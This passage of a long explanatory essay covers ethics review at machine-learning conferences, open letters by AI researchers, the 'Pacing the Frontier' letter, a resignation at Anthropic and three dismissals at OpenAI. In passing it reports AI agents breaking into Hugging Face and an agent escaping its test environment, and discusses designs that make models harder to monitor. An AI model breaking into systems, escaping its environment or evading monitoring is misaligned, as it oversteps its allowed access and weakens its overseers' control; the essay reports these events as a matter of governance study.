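Authors could use the extra page for anything, and few used it to discuss harms. Liu and colleagues found a discussion of social impact in only 33% of the papers accepted in 2021, whereas 90% of the previous year's authors had written something. They searched for phrases such as "societal impact" and may have missed some discussions, although they read a dozen of the papers without a match and found no discussion of social impact in them. Some authors may also have addressed harms in the checklist, which the final paper did not have to include. Neither missed discussions nor the checklist seems likely to explain so large a drop. Most authors apparently write about social impact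 only when a rule requires it.

Liu and colleagues then read 231 of the 2021 statements closely. Although NeurIPS had asked about harms, 36% of the statements discussed benefits. In 14%, authors attributed possible harm to malicious users. Only 26 statements proposed a way to reduce a harm, and in five cases the authors had carried it out. Other authors left this to practitioners or future research, or said that their paper shared the problems of its subfield and added no new ones. That last claim may well be true of each paper, but if every author in a subfield makes it, nobody works on the problem. It is also close to the excuse that Shevlane and Dafoe wanted researchers to give up, that someone else will soon publish the same result anyway.

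Ethics review grew at the same time. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that the organisers recruited 105 ethics reviewers and assigned them to all flagged papers, however weak the science. They meant the reviews to be "educational, not prohibitive". Ordinary reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions. The chairs accepted eight papers subject to ethical conditions, and all eight papers were eventually accepted in full. They rejected another because its authors could not have made the necessary changes in time.

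It was largely a matter of luck whether a paper got flagged. NeurIPS sent 882 papers to two independent committees as an experiment. One committee flagged 23 of them and the other 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Two committees flagging at random would have overlapped on

23 × 22 / 882 ≈ 0.6

papers, so the flags did carry some information. Even so, a paper that one committee flagged had only about a 13% chance of a flag from the other. The organisers later searched the submissions for keywords and found papers that nobody had flagged, including some that used datasets their creators had withdrawn for ethical reasons.

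The ethics reviewers were only somewhat more consistent than this. Judging by the percentages that Bengio and colleagues give, two ethics reviewers who read the same paper disagreed about a quarter of the time on whether it had an ethical problem. In roughly another 35% of cases, both found no problem. Some ordinary reviewers had flagged papers simply because they disliked them.

Authors usually took the criticism well. Liu and colleagues examined all 96 public ethics reviews, which covered 50 papers. Two thirds of the reviews asked authors to add something, such as a discussion of misuse, and six asked them to remove something. One reviewer advised a team to drop its experiments on predicting whether people are attractive. Another team agreed to replace a withdrawn image dataset, and explained that it had used the dataset because an earlier published paper had. Authors replied to 56 of the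 96 reviews and always showed some willingness to follow the advice. But the sample consists almost entirely of accepted papers, because the reviews of 215 rejected papers stayed private, and authors waiting for a decision have a strong incentive to agree with reviewers.

### The rules in 2026

NeurIPS released a provisional Code of Ethics in 2022 and published the Code before the 2023 reviews. Reviewers flagged 474 papers in 2022 and 502 in 2023, about 4% of submissions each year.

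The version of the Code of Ethics in the NeurIPS (2026) handbook for authors and reviewers prohibits a few practices but mostly asks researchers to think about possible harms. NeurIPS does not accept research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal. Researchers must pay crowdworkers at least the local minimum wage, and they should not use surveillance to predict people's race or sexuality. For most other dangers, including injury and discrimination, they need only "consider" whether their work might contribute. The Code also asks authors to release models with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards, such as conditions on access. This is the kind of publication norm that OpenAI had hoped to discuss when it announced GPT-2 seven years earlier.

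Authors do not have to write a section on broader impacts, but they must complete the checklist. Omitting it is a serious risk, because NeurIPS may reject a paper that fails its submission requirements without considering the paper's merits. Answering "no" to a checklist question is much safer, since under the handbook's guidance for reviewers this is typically not a reason to reject. However, the handbook lists failure to discuss a method's dual-use implications, meaning the harmful purposes a useful technique might also serve, as an example of a clear ethical concern. Reviewers may then ask for a revision or recommend rejection. An author can therefore safely report having discussed no harms only if the work raises no serious ones.

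A reviewer who is unsure about a paper's ethics can flag it under one of eight headings, from human subjects to environmental impact. Ethics reviewers read up to five papers each and give advice, but only the programme chairs can reject a paper. In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) limits rejections on ethical grounds to rare cases of gross violation, and says that in past cases it invited the authors to revise and resubmit. The heavier penalties in the Code include withdrawing a paper's published status and informing the authors' institutions.

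The other two leading machine-learning conferences, ICML and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), have also adopted ethics requirements for papers. ICLR's reviewers can tick a box to send a paper to ethics review, and ICLR (2023) reported accepting five papers on condition of ethical changes. Most importantly for outsiders, ICLR publishes every submission with its reviews, while NeurIPS and ICML publish a rejected paper only if its authors agree.

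### Flagged papers after rejection

Because ICLR's peer review is public, researchers can study what authors do once reviewers no longer have power over them. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) gathered 47,893 ICLR submissions from 2021 to 2026 and found 2,498 that reviewers had flagged, 1,100 of them in 2026. Of the flagged papers, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. The team searched for later public versions of these by title, author and abstract, read each likely match and kept 446. They then compared the passages each flag concerned with the same parts of the new version.

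In 217 cases (49%), there was no visible change related to the concern. In 153 (34%), the authors mainly changed the wording, for example by saying more about limitations. In the remaining 76 (17%), they changed their methods or procedures. Some removed details that identified people, some obtained approval from a review board, and others restricted access to their data or added safety tests.

Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers and interviewed three authors. Authors often made partial concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version. One author said peer reviews were "mostly to filter out papers". Another called review "an editorial process", even though that author's team had cut the disputed material and recruited 5,000 people for a new round of labelling.

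The 17% figure is low, but it probably understates the effect of flags. It leaves out projects that researchers abandoned because of a flag, and the team traced only about a quarter of the rejected and withdrawn papers. Many flags also deserved no response. If 35% of ICLR's flags were groundless, as the 2021 NeurIPS reviews suggest, and none of those flags was on the 76 changed papers, about 26% of the justified flags would have led to a real change. Ethics reviewers at NeurIPS mostly asked for more text, so some authors who changed only the wording may have done what a reviewer wanted.

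The flags may not have caused all 76 changes, because comparing two versions of a paper does not reveal why the authors revised it. The study also has no figure for how often authors act on technical criticism after a rejection, so it is hard to tell whether they ignore ethical criticism in particular or reviewers in general. One of the three interviewees compared peer review to a coin flip, which suggests that they ignore reviewers in general.

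Nishi and colleagues recommend that authors disclose earlier flags in confidence when they resubmit, so that an independent ethics reviewer can check whether the concern still stands. In 2020, NeurIPS similarly required authors to declare any rejection in the previous 12 months and summarise what they had changed. Its 2026 handbook tells reviewers not to look for a paper's earlier reviews, to protect anonymity. That is a good reason, but the rule also makes it easier for authors to submit elsewhere without resolving a problem.

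### Is a conference the right place?

Prunkl and colleagues argue that asking computer scientists to predict social consequences may be as misguided as asking an ethicist to judge whether an algorithm is computationally feasible. A British experiment supports this view. The research council EPSRC asked nanoscientists applying for grants to list the risks of their projects. Most listed minor ones such as laboratory safety, and none mentioned future effects on society. The applicants who went further had brought in specialists from other fields, which suggests that other research teams could do the same. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper did so by including authors whose main contribution was analyzing ethical questions, but few university teams could afford this. Researchers do, however, know better than anyone where their methods fail, and they can report this without training in ethics.

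Some research is too far from any application for researchers to foresee a use. In 2020, 25% of authors with theory papers opted out of the impact statement, compared with 2% of those who worked on applications. The other 75% wrote something even though NeurIPS had told them they didn't have to. In Nanayakkara and colleagues' sample, 27 statements said or implied that theoretical work had no foreseeable, negative or ethical consequences, while 30 acknowledged that the work was theoretical but described possible consequences. Theorists evidently disagree about what they can foresee. Letting them write "not applicable" seems better than making them guess.

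A more serious problem is that conferences review the ethics of research after it is finished. University review boards assess research on human subjects before it starts, and the NIH could attach its recombinant DNA rules to a grant before anyone did the experiment. The chairs of NAACL, a conference on language processing, accepted six papers on ethical conditions in 2021 and rejected one. They concluded in *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* (2021) that ethics review should happen before submission as far as possible and that a programme committee was not the best group to do it. Beygelzimer and colleagues tried to raise the questions earlier by putting the checklist in the paper template, but most authors open the template after they have run their experiments. Nishi and colleagues propose that authors submit their plans for an early ethics review. Projects could then still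 change, but the reviews would add work to a system that is already short of reviewers. Early review would not fix inconsistency either, since studies have found that different university review boards also reach very different decisions on similar research.

Finally, a conference has no say over work that companies never submit, though it does reach a good deal of company research. In 2020, 39% of accepted NeurIPS papers had at least one author from industry, and 13% had one from Google. Papers written entirely in industry opted out of the impact statement less often than those from universities (7% compared with 11%), but that 7% is only eight papers. Companies also have commercial and legal reasons to play down the risks they do mention. More importantly, they can keep their most sensitive research to themselves. No programme committee will see the evidence that Anthropic redacted from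 METR's assessment, and an employee who is worried about such work has to persuade the company or take the concern outside it.

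## Open letters, resignations and dismissals

Researchers have mostly used open letters to take concerns outside their company or field. In 2015, signatories of an open letter asked for more research. In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, FLI went further and published a letter asking all laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* names Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell among the leading researchers who signed, but Elon Musk as the only leader of an AI company. No pause followed, and Musk launched a new AI company, xAI, that year.

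Two months later the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did sign a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but it included no restrictions.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism, to set up anonymous channels to the board, regulators and independent experts, and to tolerate open criticism. They also asked companies to promise not to punish staff who publicly disclosed confidential information about risks after other routes had failed. One signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI that April. The Decoder reports that he gave up money equal to at least 85% of his family's net worth rather than sign a non-disparagement agreement.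 OpenAI released former employees from such agreements in May, after Vox had reported on them, so press coverage had achieved part of the first demand before the letter was published.

FLI's October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence went much further than the 2023 letter. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably. The heads of the largest AI companies did not sign.

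Early in 2026, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees also urged their own companies to resist pressure from the US military to loosen restrictions on its use of their AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. The Pentagon had just declared Anthropic a supply chain risk for refusing to let its technology be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

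### Pacing the Frontier

Employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Their only request was for the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and political tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI research, and they did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

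They argue that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research. Progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and society may need "the option to buy time". But each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody has the means to slow everyone down together. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explains that such means would have to verify that a slowdown was happening and hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

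On the first day, the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list as *Pacing the Frontier*. It has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Of all the signatories, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. They included Dario Amodei and several of his co-founders at Anthropic, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google's head of AI safety and alignment. By 2 August, Willison counted 1,324 signatories, including Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a rival laboratory.

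OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped to shape its wording. The signatories of the 2024 letter, by contrast, were complaining about their employers. Despite the companies' support, nearly a quarter of the later letter's first signatories withheld their names, including many at Anthropic, whose chief executive had signed.

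Many senior people signed the letter, but only a small share of staff did. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an early estimate that about 10% of staff at Anthropic, 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google DeepMind had signed. He thinks the cautious wording was worth accepting to get so many senior signatories. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whom Mowshowitz quotes, welcomed the letter but called it "softpedaling". Soares argued that if experts disagreed about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it, and no engineer would begin by saying that it could improve people's commutes.

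Soares has a point about candour. From 2023 to 2026, company leaders signed letters that described a danger or asked governments to prepare for it, but not letters whose demands would have stopped their own work. Unlike the biologists of 1974, who gave up the experiments they asked others to postpone, the signatories of 2026 gave up nothing, though they did ask for rules that could one day bind them.

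### Three objections

The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* collected the main objections. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American laboratories paced themselves. The signatories reply that they asked for an international effort, which weakens the charge that they want America to slow down alone. Dean Ball, who signed from OpenAI, thought an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to begin with. Whether China would agree, and whether either side could check on the other, is still unknown. The Trump administration has also argued that international governance of AI would hobble the United States, so the signatories have to persuade the administration before anyone can find out whether China would agree.

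Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, had a blunter objection: "It is their company. They could just stop."

Suppose the leading company is three months ahead of its nearest rival and stops for good. The rival catches up in three months and carries on. The world has gained three months at most, and the most advanced models now belong to a company that may be less careful. The company that stopped has lost its revenue and its influence over the others. Each of its rivals can reason in the same way, so they all keep going, even if every one of them would prefer that they all slowed down. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it is why a signatory can consistently think a joint stop is necessary while believing that it would be nearly useless for one company to stop alone. Two signatories, one at OpenAI and one at Google, pointed out that antitrust law, which restricts agreements between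 competitors, makes it hard for the companies to arrange a joint stop themselves.

The argument applies only to the danger that comes from the race as a whole. A company whose own agents are breaking into other people's computers can reduce that danger whatever its rivals do. The argument is also close to the excuse that someone else will do it anyway, which Shevlane and Dafoe wanted researchers to drop, but these signatories have said what rule they want the whole field to be able to adopt. If they later oppose such a rule because it would cost their company money, Sinofsky will have been right about them.

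The last objection is that large companies ask for regulation in order to shut out smaller ones. Altman's help with the wording does not ease this suspicion. But the letter contains no license, fee or threshold that would favor anyone, and a limit on the most advanced work would bind the leaders first and give others time to catch up. One OpenAI signatory described himself as "firmly opposed to regulatory capture" and signed anyway. The objection will be easier to judge once there is a specific proposal, because a costly licensing system could protect incumbents, while a simple limit on the pace of development would not.

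### What followed the letter

The day after publication, Altman said he had talked to White House officials about the need to pace AI development. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, linked the letter to his proposed bill for an AI kill switch. In September, the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) called the agents' recent behavior "a warning shot to us all." By early December, Congress had not passed a law creating what the signatories wanted.

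Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training while they investigated what their models had done, and attributes this partly to employees' concern. The break-in was probably the larger cause, since Altman said it had forced OpenAI to pause. The restraint was brief. On 28 August, a month after the letter, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

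### A resignation at Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, who had signed "Pacing the Frontier", resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years on training research, the last four months at Anthropic and the rest at OpenAI. In a series of posts, he wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He thought that OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but were locked into the race by their belief that no competitor would behave as responsibly as they would.

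Colleagues who stayed agreed with him in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (making it reliably do what people intend). Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, said, speaking for himself, that more senior employees tended to be more concerned.

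Critics made the common accusation that talk of extinction is a way to advertise a powerful product, but it fits Coxon poorly. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. He still owns shares in OpenAI, but he criticised that company too.

Coxon's warning is harder to assess than his sincerity. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but feared what competition would make it do later. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) argued that it was reckless to ignore people who see unreleased models, but acknowledged that such vague warnings were "impossible to validate or appraise". Employees can say they are frightened without breaking a confidence, but the details outsiders need to judge whether the fear is justified are usually the ones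 the employer wants to keep secret.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Three weeks later OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the report, *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, which the newspaper did not name.

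OpenAI told CBS News in *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) that its investigation had confirmed that the three researchers it dismissed "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It said this broke the trust its work depends on and described a pattern of misconduct. After the researchers published their own account, the company repeated that they had violated "clear policies" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI has not said publicly what information was involved or what each researcher did.

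The researchers gave their account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni describe three quite different cases in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*.

Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said elsewhere that OpenAI cited how he communicated with METR as the reason for his dismissal, without further details, although talking to METR was his job. The letter says that the investigation was unprecedented, that OpenAI was still writing its policies as it went along, and that he tried to follow them as they stood.

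Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable. Developers can currently learn a good deal about what a model is planning from the reasoning it writes before answering, and safety researchers fear that new designs will make this impossible. Balesni says he discussed the work with board members and senior executives, checked with his managers, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

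Wang says she had permission to use an executive's email for recruiting and asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but the department failed to do so. By her account, she then opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes, and no outsiders were involved.

All three deny leaking to The Information, a technology news site, for an article about less monitorable designs. They say the article damaged their own work. They also mention rumours about a board-level memo, which they say OpenAI never raised with them.

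They ended with three recommendations. OpenAI should keep the promise Altman made on 12 September to embed outside safety auditors, and not use the dismissals as a reason to drop it. It should not go ahead with developments that make its models harder to monitor while its safety depends on monitoring them. It should also reaffirm that staff may raise concerns inside and outside the company, with written rules for working with safety organisations.

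The two sides agree that the company dismissed three people over their access to information or their handling of it. They disagree about whether the rules were clear, whether managers had approved what Korbak and Balesni did, and why OpenAI reacted so severely. Balesni believes the three lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests, which OpenAI denies. Outsiders cannot settle this without seeing the messages and the policies in force when the researchers sent them. Even if OpenAI is right about the rules, the researchers' other worry remains. If safety staff cannot tell which conversations with an evaluator are allowed, they will have fewer of them, whatever the company intended.

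OpenAI had already dismissed two other researchers who had worked on safety, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in 2024 for allegedly leaking information, as The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* reported.

### Confidentiality and the duty to warn

Employees' duty of confidentiality covers more than trade secrets, for reasons that someone who cares only about safety can accept. An account of how an agent escaped its test environment could help someone attack the next environment. Colleagues who expect leaks stop writing down their doubts, and a company that cannot trust its staff to be discreet with outsiders will let in fewer evaluators.

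The expertise that gives employees access to confidential information also gives them a duty to warn of risks. The ACM's code of ethics tries to reconcile this duty with the duty of confidentiality. It requires members to report signs of risk and accepts that whistleblowing may be necessary if leaders do not act, but cautions that misguided reports can also do harm. Members must respect confidences unless the information is evidence of a breach of the law, the organisation's rules or the code, and even then they may disclose it only to the appropriate authorities.

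That order makes sense because of the unilateralist's curse, since the one employee who publishes an alarming result may be the one who has misread it. A regulator can examine a mistaken report and keep it private, but a newspaper article is permanent. However, the rule assumes there is an authority with the competence to act, and for most AI risks there has not been one. This is partly why researchers talk to METR, which has expertise but no legal powers.

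California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, forbids frontier developers to silence or punish staff who report that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the Act. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of contributing, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than a billion dollars of damage. Staff may report to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, or to people inside the company with authority over them or the power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. The European Union's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act since August 2026. It protects people who go public in some circumstances, such as when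 there is an imminent danger.

California's Act protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, which excludes contractors and most engineers. The state's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report suspected lawbreaking, but much of what worries AI researchers is legal. The Act does not cover disclosures to journalists, other companies or a nonprofit such as METR. On the researchers' own account, it would have done little to protect Korbak's messages to METR or Balesni's work with competitors, though it might cover what Balesni told his superiors if the danger was specific enough. A general fear of where the AI race is leading, like Coxon's, would probably not qualify.

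### Staying or leaving

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Coxon urged other staff to rethink their work. The usual argument for staying is that a less careful person would take the job. This is somewhat persuasive for someone like Korbak, who helped outside investigators understand what OpenAI's agents had done, and much less so for someone whose work mainly makes models more capable. Anthropic uses the same argument for staying in the AI race, and the weakness in both cases is that everyone involved can believe it at once.

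Employees who leave can speak more freely, and the money they give up is evidence that they mean what they say. But their knowledge goes out of date within months. The public learned from Hubinger's statement, and could not have learned from Coxon's, that the person in charge of the problem at Anthropic did not think the company was clearly on track to solve it. Staying seems easier to defend for employees who are willing to say such things publicly and whose employers let them. Even if OpenAI was within its rights, its dismissals make staff less sure that their employers will let them speak.

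In September Nolan reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were both said to be working on more powerful models, some of which the public may never see. Nolan had reported in July that one of the two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face was a research prototype, which the company said it never intended to release. If companies keep their strongest models for internal use only, outsiders will depend on what employees and invited evaluators are willing to say about them.
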